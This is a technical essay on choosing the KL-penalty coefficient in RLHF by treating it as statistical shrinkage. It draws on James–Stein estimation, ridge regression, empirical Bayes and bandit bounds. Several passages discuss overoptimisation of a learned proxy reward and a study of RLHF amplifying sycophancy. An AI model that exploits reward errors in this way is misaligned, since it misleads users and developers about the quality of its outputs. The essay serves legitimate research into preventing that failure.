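# Choosing the KL coefficient as a shrinkage problem: cross-validation, empirical Bayes and risk estimates

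## What the KL coefficient does and what statisticians mean by shrinkage

Developers who train a language model to score well on a learned reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The KL coefficient, β, is the weight on that penalty. A large β keeps the trained model close to the starting model, and a small β gives the reward more influence. Since the 1950s, statisticians have worked on how far to pull a noisy estimate toward a prior guess, a problem that looks much the same. They call this pull "shrinkage" and have methods for choosing its strength from data.

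### Training a policy on a learned reward

For any prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. Viewed as a probability distribution over responses, the model is a policy, π. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first collect people's judgments about which of two responses is better and fit a reward model that predicts those judgments. The reward model turns a prompt and a response into a number, r(x, y). The developers then adjust the policy so that its responses earn high numbers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective of this second stage as

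E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation runs over responses that the policy itself produces. π_ref is the reference policy, a fixed model that is usually the one from before reward training. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities on the trained policy's own responses:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. A policy that behaved just like the reference, but gave only responses from a set that the reference draws from one time in a thousand, would have a KL divergence of log 1000, or about 6.9. Measuring it takes little compute, since it only requires sampling a response, computing its log-probability under both models, and subtracting. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026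 use this KL penalty.

The objective has an exact solution, the tilted policy:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. For a given prompt, the definitions above rearrange the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_β. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, adds the one condition the result needs, which is that the reference policy's average of exp(r/β) be finite. Any reward with an upper limit satisfies it. Physicists know the same formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

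If the rewards of two responses differ by one point, the tilt multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by exp(1/β). At β = 10 that factor is 1.1, so the odds stay close to those under the reference policy. At β = 1 it is 2.7, and at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. Doubling both β and every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so a value of β can be interpreted only if the scale of the reward is known.

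As β goes to infinity, the tilted policy becomes the reference policy. As β goes to zero, it concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy could produce, a limit that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes. For any β in between, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that the tilted policy has the highest expected reward of any policy at the same KL divergence from the reference. (That paper uses β for the inverse of the coefficient here.) The objective therefore gives a curve of optimal policies, and choosing a point on it requires some other criterion.

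There are two possible reasons for the KL penalty. The first is to preserve variety. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect, since a language model should produce a range of responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly predicts that when β is small and the model being trained cannot represent the tilted policy exactly, training drifts toward policies that repeat a few valid outputs. The second reason is that the reward is wrong. Shrinkage addresses only this second reason, so a coefficient that was ideal for correcting reward errors could still be too small to preserve the variety that developers want.

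### Why maximising a reward selects its errors

Developers care about the true reward, which is the actual quality of a response. The reward model's score, called the proxy reward, is only an estimate of it. Some of the error comes from the annotators' judgments used to train the model. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time, and a third in which annotators agreed with the researchers 63% of the time. Some also comes from the fitted model, which can give high scores to odd texts unlike anything the annotators compared.

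Even if the errors in the proxy reward average zero, the response with the highest score tends to have a true reward below that score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proved this for decisions in general and gave the effect its name. The proof, as set out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), compares the option with the highest estimate to the option that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is at most as high, so its overestimate is at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

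The effect is sizable. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options that are all equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors. The winner's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, and 1.54 with ten. The excess is smaller when the options really differ. With three options one standard deviation apart, the decision maker finds the best one 73% of the time and the average excess is 0.54. The original article reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. Errors that the options share also reduce the effect, because they raise every estimate together and give no option an advantage.

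A tilted policy does not pick a single winner, but the same thing happens to it by degrees. A theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), whose main subject is models that tell users what they want to hear, gives the change in any trait g of the responses. In the notation used here, the tilted policy's average of g exceeds the reference's average by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x),

with the covariance taken over the reference's responses. Now let g be the proxy reward's own error. If the errors are independent of the true reward, the covariance is positive at every β, and the tilted policy's responses are overrated on average even when the reference's are not. Differentiating with respect to 1/β shows that the overrating grows as β falls.

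The same calculation limits what the curse can explain. If the errors are independent, lowering β still raises the true reward, though by less than it raises the proxy reward. For the true reward to fall, the two rewards must be negatively correlated among the responses that the policy has come to favour. Experiments do find such declines, called overoptimisation, so the errors in real rewards cannot be independent noise.

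Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy, combining it with a prior expectation, and ranking the options by the result. They call this "disciplined skepticism". If every option has the same prior and the same amount of noise, the adjustment lowers the winner's estimate without changing which option wins. The ranking changes only when some estimates deserve more trust than others.

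### Shrinkage

A well-known example of the adjustment comes from baseball. In the chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, the statistician Bradley Efron takes 18 major-league players after their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season and predicts each one's success rate for the rest of the year. One set of predictions uses each player's rate so far, which was .400 for Roberto Clemente and .178 for Thurman Munson. The other moves each rate toward the group average of .265, keeping only about a fifth of the distance, which gives .294 for Clemente and .247 for Munson. Their later rates were .346 and .316. Over all 18 players, the shrunken predictions had 28% of the squared error of the raw ones. Shrinking helps because a player's rate over only 45 attempts reflects a lot of luck as well as skill.

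The right amount of pull follows from a short calculation. Let each measurement equal a true value plus noise with variance σ², and let the true values vary around a mean M with variance τ². Replace each measurement z by M + b(z − M), where b is the fraction of the distance to keep. The expected squared error is then

b²σ² + (1 − b)²τ².

The first term is variance, the noise that survives. The second is squared bias, the systematic error that comes from pulling true values toward M. Keeping everything (b = 1) removes the bias and retains all the noise; keeping nothing does the reverse. The sum is smallest at

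b = τ²/(τ² + σ²) = B.

B is the share of the measurements' variance that is signal, called their reliability. At this setting the expected error falls from σ² to Bσ², so when signal and noise have equal variance, shrinking halfway removes half the error. If the true values and the noise are both normally distributed, the shrunken estimate is also the exact Bayesian answer, the average true value given the measurement.

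All this assumes that somebody knows M, τ² and σ². In 1956 Charles Stein proved something that needs no prior at all. For three or more normal means with known noise variance, the raw measurements are never the best estimates by total squared error: another rule has a lower expected total whatever the true values happen to be. Stein and a student, Willard James, published an explicit rule in 1961. For N measurements shrunk toward zero, the James–Stein estimator is

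(1 − (N − 2)σ²/S) · z, where S is the sum of the squared measurements.

The fraction (N − 2)σ²/S is an estimate of 1 − B. If the true values came from a normal distribution around zero, it would equal σ²/(τ² + σ²) on average, so the measurements can be used together to estimate how much to shrink each one. Estimating the amount this way raises the expected error modestly compared with knowing τ². The increase is 20% in Efron's chapter for ten measurements with equal signal and noise. The baseball predictions use a version that shrinks toward the group average and needs at least four measurements.

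Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, describes shrinkage as a deliberate bias that improves accuracy across the group, though it can make individual estimates worse. In one simulation from the earlier chapter, nine true values lie between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth is 4.00. The James–Stein rule cuts the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 but nearly doubles the error on the tenth value, from 1.08 to 2.04. This matters for reward training, which concentrates weight on the highest-scoring responses. Some of those score high by luck and others are truly exceptional, and uniform shrinkage lowers the scores of both.

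### A penalty whose right strength is known

Ridge regression brings shrinkage into the form of a penalty. It predicts outcomes y from inputs X with a vector of coefficients θ, choosing θ to minimise

‖y − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ‖².

The first part measures how badly the predictions fit, and the second charges for coefficients far from zero. The KL objective has the same build, with the proxy reward in place of the fit and the reference policy in place of zero. Here, though, theory supplies the weight. If the noise has variance σ² and the coefficients come from a normal distribution around zero with variance τ², then, as Hastie (2020) explains in *Ridge Regularization*, the ridge estimate is the Bayesian one when

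λ = σ²/τ².

The penalty λ should equal the ratio of noise to signal, σ²/τ². With one measurement per coefficient, the ridge estimate is the measurement divided by 1 + λ, so this choice of λ gives exactly the factor B.

Hastie also notes that a penalty on the coefficients is equivalent to a cap on their size, since each λ corresponds to some cap. Similarly, developers often adjust β during KL training to hold the divergence near a target, a practice that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) mentions. They then have to choose the target instead of β.

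In practice, σ² and τ² are rarely known, and their ratio gives the best λ only on average over the prior. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) shows that for a particular set of coefficients, the best λ also depends on how those coefficients align with the directions in which the inputs vary. Statisticians therefore choose λ from data, in one of three ways.

- **Cross-validation** leaves part of the data out, fits the model at several penalty strengths, and keeps the strength that predicts the left-out part best. In a simulation of Hastie's with 100 observations and 54 coefficients, leaving out one observation at a time led to a reasonable λ.
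- **Empirical Bayes** estimates the prior from the same data it will shrink, and reads off the strength which that prior implies. The James–Stein estimator is an example.
- **Unbiased risk estimates** start from the error on the fitted data, which is too optimistic, and add a correction so that the result equals the expected loss on average. Stein's version, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) recommends for choosing a ridge penalty, needs no held-out data but assumes Gaussian noise.

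Korbak and colleagues interpret the KL objective in Bayesian terms, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They concede that this view offers "limited guidance" on choosing hyperparameters, the settings, such as β, that developers fix before training. Ridge regression has a formula for its penalty and three ways of estimating the penalty when the formula's inputs are unknown. Can we use the same methods to choose how far a policy should move from its reference?

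## Mathematical evidence: when a KL penalty is shrinkage and when it is not

The methods for choosing a ridge penalty are all meant to keep squared error small, whereas developers who train a policy want a high true reward. Under some assumptions these goals are equivalent, and the KL coefficient then has a correct value that depends on noise and signal, as the ridge penalty λ does. Under other assumptions, noise is not a reason to use a KL penalty.

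### Small moves away from the reference

Suppose training changes the policy only slightly. Let d be the change in the model's parameters, starting from the reference. Then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≈ ½ dᵀF d,

where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how fast the policy's log-probabilities change as the parameters move. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) gives the standard derivation by Taylor expansion. The first-order term vanishes because probabilities always sum to one, which leaves the quadratic term.

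The expected reward has a similar expansion, gᵀd − ½ dᵀH d, where g is its slope at the reference and H its curvature, the rate at which further movement stops paying. Subtracting β times the KL divergence and setting the derivative to zero gives

d = (H + βF)⁻¹ g.

This is the ridge solution, with H in place of XᵀX, g in place of Xᵀy, F in place of the identity matrix and β in place of λ. In coordinates that make H and F diagonal, with entries h_i and f_i, the penalty multiplies the unpenalised change in direction i by

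h_i / (h_i + βf_i).

Directions in which the reward curves sharply keep most of their change, and flat directions go back toward the reference.

In one simple case the formula is exact at any distance. Suppose the policy draws a single number y from a normal distribution with fixed variance s² and an adjustable mean, which is zero for the reference, and the reward is −(h/2)(y − m)², which peaks at m. The best mean under the penalty is then m · h/(h + β/s²), which is ordinary shrinkage of m toward zero.

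The correspondence is weaker than it looks for language models because the approximation holds only when d is small. A large β makes d small, but it also makes βF much larger than H, so the solution is close to F⁻¹g/β. *Understanding the Effects of Second-Order Approximations in Natural Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same formula for a penalty that ties each training step to the previous one. In that setting the KL weight is the inverse of a step size. It scales every direction equally, and without the penalty there is no finite solution to shrink. The KL penalty behaves like ridge only if the expected reward peaks near the reference. If the model can represent the tilted policy exactly, each log-probability changes by r/β plus a constant, so β acts as an inverse step size at every distance from the reference.

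A quadratic penalty can also come from a Gaussian prior on the parameters. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) derives one for a network that learns a second task after a first, using the Fisher information to summarise what was learned about the parameters from the first task's data. Both tasks use log-likelihood losses, so the penalty and the second task's loss share a unit and the data determine their relative weight, whereas a learned reward generally has no such unit.

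### The reference as a prior over responses

The Bayesian interpretation by Korbak and colleagues holds at any distance from the reference. It comes from control as inference, which defines an event, "this response is optimal", whose probability is proportional to exp(r/β). If the reference is the prior, the posterior given this event is the tilted policy. KL-penalised training is then a form of variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior that is hard to compute. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole sequence of states and actions.

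Because the result needs no assumption about noise, it cannot be used to choose β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a strong penalty corresponds to a modest Bayesian update and a weak one to treating the reward as near-certain evidence. Both updates are valid Bayesian inference, because exp(r/β) is defined to be the likelihood for any β. The posterior is also a distribution over responses rather than over true rewards, so the noise variance σ² does not appear in it.

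Some rewards have a natural unit. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, make the common assumption that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, a reward advantage of Δ means that annotators prefer the better response with odds of exp(Δ) to one. With β = 1, the optimal policy's odds between two responses are the reference's odds multiplied by the odds that an annotator would prefer the first. With β = 0.1, the annotator's odds are raised to the tenth power before multiplying. This gives β = 1 a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that β = 1 leads to the highest true reward.

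### When staying close is part of the goal

To bring noise in, we have to say what the developers want. Suppose they would keep a KL penalty with weight β₀ even if they could see the true reward R. They might value variety, or, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues, they might not want the reward maximised without limit in the first place. Their goal is then

E[R] − β₀ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

They see only the proxy reward r, which is R plus noise of variance σ². Assume that the noise is independent and normal with the same variance for every response, and that the true rewards for a prompt are normal around a common mean M with variance τ². The best coefficient then follows from a short derivation. Given r, the average value of R is M + B(r − M), where B is the reliability τ²/(τ² + σ²). Expected reward is a weighted sum of the responses' rewards, so the developers can replace each R by this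 average. Apart from a constant, the goal becomes B · E[r] − β₀ · KL, and dividing by B gives the usual training objective with

β = β₀/B = β₀(1 + σ²/τ²).

The coefficient should be β₀ if the proxy is perfect and twice β₀ if half the variance of the proxy reward is noise. Multiplying every reward by B and training with β₀ would have the same effect as adjusting the coefficient. M can differ between prompts without changing anything, since a constant added to all of a prompt's rewards cancels. But if the proxy is more reliable on arithmetic than on poetry, each needs its own coefficient.

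We can calculate how much the choice of coefficient matters if we also assume that the proxy rewards of the reference's responses are normally distributed. The tilted policy's average proxy reward then exceeds the reference's by (τ² + σ²)/β, and its KL divergence is (τ² + σ²)/(2β²). (The rise in proxy reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues mention an RLHF project that observed roughly this relationship, and say that their Bayesian view does not yet explain it.) The true reward rises by only B times as much as the proxy reward. The table shows the results when developers ignore the noise and train with β₀. The last column gives the improvement over the reference, measured by the developers' own goal, as a share of the improvement at the best coefficient.

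| Reliability B | Best coefficient | Share of the best improvement at β = β₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 β₀ | 99% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 β₀ | 94% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 β₀ | 56% |
| 0.5 | 2 β₀ | 0% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 β₀ | −125% |

When the proxy is fairly reliable, correcting for its noise hardly matters. At a reliability of one half, ignoring the noise removes all the benefit of training, and below that, training without the correction is worse than keeping the reference. Setting the coefficient too low does more harm than setting it too high by the same factor. Doubling the best coefficient preserves 75% of the improvement, while halving it preserves none.

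This case is shrinkage. Compared with a policy trained on the true rewards, the policy trained with β₀ on noisy rewards falls short by σ²/(2β₀). With the corrected coefficient, the shortfall is Bσ²/(2β₀), so the correction multiplies it by B, the same factor by which shrinkage reduces squared error. When the KL penalty is part of the goal, then, the shortfall is proportional to the square of the reward errors, and the statistical theory applies almost unchanged.

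### Equal noise alone gives no reason for a penalty

When β₀ is zero, the developers want the highest true reward and have no other reason to stay near the reference. The formula then gives β = 0, however noisy the proxy is.

Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the best policy puts all its weight on the response with the highest posterior mean. As with Smith and Winkler's adjustment, shrinking every reward toward M by the same factor does not change which response ranks highest. Take three responses with proxy rewards 0, 1 and 2, a common prior mean of 1, and noise with a hundred times the variance of the signal. The posterior means are 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01. The third response is probably not meaningfully better than the others, but it still has the highest expected reward, and any KL penalty would move probability away from it.

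In estimation, an estimate that is too high adds to the squared error, but selection depends only on the order of the estimates. The optimizer's curse still applies to the winner's proxy reward, but the developers could not have avoided it by choosing differently.

A developer who fears the worst case has another reason for a penalty. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that the KL-penalised objective is equivalent to a game. The policy chooses its probabilities, and an imaginary opponent then lowers some rewards and raises others. In the notation used here, with Δ(y) as the amount by which the opponent lowers the reward of response y, the opponent may choose any changes for which

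Σ π_ref(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

The worst choice is Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so the opponent lowers rewards most for the responses whose probability training has raised by the largest factor. Against the tilted policy, this makes all rewards equal. If the reference gives the three responses above probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then at β = 1 the opponent changes their rewards from 0, 1 and 2 to 0.77 each.

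This argument justifies a penalty even when the noise is equal and the reference is uninformative. It also makes β a measure of how large an error the developers want to guard against. For a response that the reference gives with probability p, the opponent can lower the reward by at most β log(1/p). But the opponent is an assumption about the developers' caution, which can't be estimated from the data. Cross-validation, empirical Bayes and risk estimates target average performance, so none of them would recover this β.

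### When the reference predicts quality

The calculation changes if the reference carries information about which responses are good. It often should, since developers usually train it on examples of good answers. Suppose that before seeing the proxy reward, the expected true reward of a response is

c · log π_ref(y) + constant,

where c is the number of reward points that each unit of log-probability is worth. Keep the equal noise σ² and let τ² be the variance of true rewards around this new prior mean. Averaging the prior mean and the proxy reward in the usual proportions gives a posterior mean of

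B · [r(y) + (cσ²/τ²) · log π_ref(y)] + constant.

The response that maximises this also maximises π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) for

β = cσ²/τ².

So the best single response is the most probable response (the mode) of the tilted policy at this β. β grows with the noise and falls to zero when the proxy is perfect. It is also zero when the reference carries no information about quality, because c is then zero.

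The three responses show the effect. Their values of r + β log π_ref are

- 0 − 0.51β for the first response,
- 1 − 1.20β for the second,
- 2 − 2.30β for the third.

The third response is the mode when β is below about 0.91, the second when β is between about 0.91 and 1.44, and the first, which has the highest reference probability, when β is higher. If c is 1, the best response changes at the same values of the ratio of noise to signal. A developer who thinks noise and signal are equal should then give the second response, though it has neither the highest proxy reward nor the highest reference probability.

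However, a policy trained with the KL penalty doesn't always give the mode. At β = 1 the tilted policy samples the three responses with probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With c = 1 and equal noise and signal, their posterior means, leaving out the constant, are −0.26, −0.10 and −0.15. The average is −0.20 under the reference, −0.16 under the tilted policy and −0.10 under a policy that always gives the second response. Because it samples at random, the tilted policy misses more than 60% of the available improvement over the reference.

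Lowering β reduces the randomness, but it also changes the ranking. The best tilted policy here has β of about 0.43 and an average of −0.145. It gives the third response 74% of the time, even though the second is better. A developer who searched for β by measuring the true reward of sampled responses would therefore find a value less than half of cσ²/τ².

A second setting, the temperature T, can remove the conflict. Raising the tilted policy's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one leaves the mode unchanged. As T falls toward zero, all the probability moves to the mode. β then determines which response is the mode, and T controls how often the policy gives it. The temperature that developers normally set when sampling from a language model applies to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it only approximates this.

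The assumption about the reference is also hard to defend for whole responses. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so an answer of 400 tokens usually has a far lower log-probability than one of 100. If c were the same for both, the prior would usually rank long answers lower. When a good answer can be worded in a thousand equally likely ways, each wording has only a thousandth of the answer's total probability. The reference may predict quality well only among answers of similar length and form.

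### When some rewards are noisier than others

A reward model is probably more accurate for some responses than others, contrary to the equal-noise assumption. Each response then has its own reliability, and shrinkage can change their ranking even if all have the same prior mean. In the single-number policy, for example, suppose the true peak μ is normal around zero with variance τ², and the developers see only a noisy estimate m with variance σ². Apart from a constant, the proxy reward's error is h · y · (m − μ), which is zero at the reference mean and grows with distance from it. The best mean is Bm, and a KL penalty produces it at β = hs²σ²/τ². The penalty helps there because the reward is less certain further from the reference.

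Something similar happens when the training data come from the reference itself. In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) study a learner that gets n noisy ratings of responses sampled from the reference and cannot collect more. A response with reference probability π_ref(y) is rated about n · π_ref(y) times. If each rating has noise variance v, the response's average rating has variance of about v/(n · π_ref(y)), so rare responses have the least reliable reward estimates. The algorithm they analyse subtracts a penalty proportional to one over the square root of the response's count from its average rating before tilting the reference.

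With ten ratings, the three responses would appear about six, three and one times. If the true rewards have a common prior mean of zero and v is four times τ², the reliabilities are 0.60, 0.43 and 0.20, and the posterior means are 0, 0.43 and 0.40. The second response overtakes the third, even though we haven't assumed that the reference is informative about quality. If v equals τ², the third still has the higher posterior mean, at 1.00 against 0.75.

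A KL penalty corrects for this kind of noise in the right direction but by the wrong amounts. If one response is a hundred times rarer than another, the standard error of its reward is ten times as large, and moving all the probability to it instead of the other adds β log 100, or about 4.6β, to the penalty. If it is ten thousand times rarer, the standard error is a hundred times as large, but the extra penalty only doubles.

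Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) turn this into a general objection in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They measure distance by the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference's responses. If the squared reward error averages ε² on the reference's responses, then the average error on another policy's responses is at most of the order of ε · √(1 + χ²). KL offers no comparable guarantee. For example, a policy might behave like the reference half the time and otherwise give a response that the reference gives once in a million. Its KL divergence is about 6.2, which might not look alarming, but its χ² divergence is about 125,000.

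An example with four responses illustrates the problem. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe response with a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, and their true rewards are 1 and 0. The fourth response has reward 0 and takes up the remaining probability. With n examples, there is a constant chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then swap their values. If it does, the paper's formulas with n = 100 show that the KL-tilted policy gives the bad rare response about 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 10% at β = 0.2. At β = 1 this falls to 1%, but the policy gives the fourth response 37% of the time. In a more elaborate version of the example, every β fails, while a penalty that includes the χ² divergence keeps the loss relative to the safe response near 1/√n.

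This is strong evidence that the KL coefficient can't fully correct for uneven noise, at least when the reward data come only from the reference. The coefficient is also still hard to choose. Huang and colleagues note that the best value for their own method depends on unknown quantities, and that it is unclear how to select it from data. Reweighting by reference probability also can't be relied on to correct heavy-tailed or systematic errors.

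### Part of the goal or a remedy for error

The KL coefficient can express part of the goal or compensate for reward errors, and research on bandits shows how different these two roles are. A bandit is a decision problem in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a noisy reward for that option alone. In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees some information, such as a prompt, before each choice.

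Zhao and colleagues show that, for small ε, a learner needs about 1/(β₀ε) ratings, times a factor for the complexity of the possible reward functions, to come within ε of the best achievable value of E[R] − β₀ · KL. Earlier analyses gave 1/ε², the same as for reward without the KL penalty. The new count is smaller whenever ε is below β₀. With β₀ = 0.1, reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes ten times as many ratings, compared with a hundred times as many under the earlier result. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

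Their upper bound assumes that the reference covers the possible responses well enough. The algorithm collects ratings in two batches, the first from the reference and the second from a policy tilted by the first batch's reward estimates. A lemma shows that the loss is at most 1/β₀ times the mean squared error of the estimated reward. This gives the fast rate, because squared errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, while unsquared errors shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. The shortfall of σ²/(2β₀) in the normal case above has the same form.

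The improvement depends on scoring the learner by the penalised goal. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, find two regimes for a learner that chooses among K options over T rounds, with mean rewards between 0 and 1. When β₀ is above √(K/T), which is 0.1 for 100 options and 10,000 rounds, the total shortfall grows at most like (K/β₀) · log²T, ignoring smaller factors. Below that, it grows like √(KT), as in an ordinary bandit. They warn that an algorithm with a small penalised shortfall may still do poorly on plain reward, and that the 1/ε² requirement still applies to studies that measure plain reward.

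Suppose developers care only about plain reward and use the penalty as a remedy. If the mean squared reward error is at most a/n on the responses that matter, the lemma implies that their policy's loss relative to any target policy π* is at most

β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + a/(βn).

The first term is the bias from staying close to the reference, and the second is the loss from reward errors. The bound is smallest when β = √(a/(n · KL(π* ‖ π_ref))), and the loss then falls only as 1/√n instead of at the faster rate. The assumption about a is also optimistic, since a smaller β moves the policy toward responses on which the reward model has less data.

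One way to tell the two jobs apart is to ask what should happen to the coefficient as the data accumulate. If the penalty is part of the goal, the coefficient should fall toward β₀ and stay there. If it is only a remedy, it should fall toward zero. For a developer with both motives, the derivations above combine. With goal weight β₀, an informative reference and equal noise, the best policy has the same mode as the tilted policy with

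β = β₀/B + cσ²/τ².

The best policy is less random than that tilted policy, however, and reproducing it exactly requires sampling whole responses from the tilted policy at temperature T = β₀/(β₀ + (1 − B)c). With B = 0.5, β₀ = 0.5 and c = 1, β = 2 and T = 0.5. If c is zero, the temperature is 1 and the KL coefficient alone is enough. If β₀ is zero, the temperature is zero and the best policy always gives the tilted policy's most likely response. In every case, the part of β that corrects for noise depends on the ratio σ²/τ², which developers would have to estimate from data.

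## Mathematical evidence: empirical Bayes estimates of the coefficient

Developers can't measure τ² directly because they never see the true rewards. They do see the scores, whose variance is τ² + σ². If they can estimate σ² separately, they can subtract it from this variance to estimate τ² and then the reliability B, as empirical Bayes does.

### How the spread of the data gives the amount of shrinkage

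The James–Stein estimator uses (N − 2)σ²/S as its estimate of 1 − B, where S is the sum of the N squared measurements. If the noise is normal and the true values are normal around zero, the measurements are normal with variance τ² + σ². S is then τ² + σ² times a chi-square variable (the sum of N squared standard normal variables). The reciprocal of a chi-square variable averages 1/(N − 2), so

E[(N − 2)σ²/S] = σ²/(τ² + σ²) = 1 − B.

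Efron and Carl Morris developed this empirical Bayes approach in a 1973 article. Their 1975 paper, *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, applied it to the baseball averages, on a transformed scale where the noise variance is one. On that scale, the squared distances of the 18 players from their mean add up to about 19. Luck alone would produce 17 on average, so most of the spread is probably noise. The version that shrinks toward the mean uses N − 3, which gives 1 − B = 15/19 = 0.79. This estimate is rough because a sum over 18 players has a standard error of about a third of its value. If the sum S is very small, the formula gives a negative B, which Efron and Morris set to zero.

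The marginal likelihood leads to almost the same answer. It is the probability density of the observed data for a given τ², with the unknown true values averaged out. Apart from a constant, its logarithm here is

−(N/2) · log(τ² + σ²) − S/(2(τ² + σ²)).

The first term favours a small variance, because a density spread over a wider range is lower everywhere. The second term favours a large variance, which makes large measurements less surprising. They balance at τ² + σ² = S/N, so the estimate of 1 − B is Nσ²/S instead of (N − 2)σ²/S.

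Maximum likelihood also works when some measurements are noisier than others. Efron and Morris used it on infection rates for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The samples differed in size, so each city had its own noise variance, but they estimated a single τ² of 0.012 for all the cities, with a standard error of 0.004. The city with the highest measured rate also had one of the noisiest measurements. Its estimate kept only 12% of the measured rate's distance from the average, and the city fell from first place to twelfth. The estimate for the second-place city, which had a much more precise measurement, kept 90%.

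### Estimating σ² and β for a reward model

To apply this to the KL coefficient, developers need an estimate of the noise in the reward model's scores. One way is to resample the preference data with replacement, retrain the reward model on each resample, and score the same responses with each retrained model. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't affect the policy, so developers should first subtract each model's mean score for a prompt from its scores for that prompt. The variance of a response's score across the retrained models then estimates σ². The variance of the original model's scores across several reference responses to one prompt estimates τ² + σ². This procedure is derived from the normal model with equal noise and is not an established method for language models.

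Suppose the scores for a prompt have a total variance of 4 and the retrained models disagree with a variance of 1. Then τ² = 3 and B = 3/4. If the developers would want a coefficient of β₀ = 0.1 even with a perfect reward, the formula β₀/B gives

β = 0.1/0.75 ≈ 0.133.

The correction is worth making, but the gain is modest. In the normal case, leaving β at 0.1 would achieve 89% of the best possible improvement over the reference.

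Sampling error is manageable if prompts share a common B. With 16 responses to a single prompt, the estimated total variance has a standard error of about 37%, which could put β anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.17. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to about 4%. By the formula in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, estimating B multiplies the ideal Bayesian expected squared error by 1 + 2σ²/(Nτ²), an increase of less than 0.1% for 1,000 scores and these variances. The formula assumes that σ² is known, but σ² is the harder quantity to estimate accurately.

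If the reference policy predicts quality, developers can also use the data to estimate c in the extra term cσ²/τ². The same chapter demonstrates the method on kidney-function scores for 157 volunteers of different ages, shrinking each score toward a regression line on age instead of toward the overall mean. One 55-year-old scored −0.01, and the line predicts −1.46 at that age. With a noise variance of one, the chapter's formula gives an estimate of −0.45. For a reward model, developers would regress the scores on log π_ref. The slope estimates c, and the variance around the line replaces the total variance. If the slope were 0.3 and the variances above had been measured around the line, the extra term would be 0.1 and β would rise to 0.233. The regression should compare only responses of similar length, because log-probability falls with length.

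### Errors that all the reward models share

Retraining reveals only errors that change when the data change. If most annotators prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, every resample will contain that preference and every retrained model will learn it. The reward models will also share any misunderstanding they inherit from the language model they all started from. These shared errors still add to the variance of the scores, so they remain after the subtraction and count as signal.

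In the example, suppose a shared error of variance 1 accounts for part of the apparent signal. The total is still 4, but the real τ² is 2, B is 0.5 and the best coefficient is 0.2. Training at 0.133 then gives 75% of the improvement that the best coefficient would give, and training at 0.1 gives none. If the shared error has variance 2, B is 0.25 and the best coefficient is 0.4. Training at 0.133 is then worse than keeping the reference, and the loss is three times the gain from the best coefficient.

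More data of the same kind makes this problem harder to notice. As developers collect more preferences, the retrained models agree more closely, the estimate of σ² falls toward zero, and the recommended β falls toward β₀. Developers would then relax the penalty even if the shared error had not shrunk.

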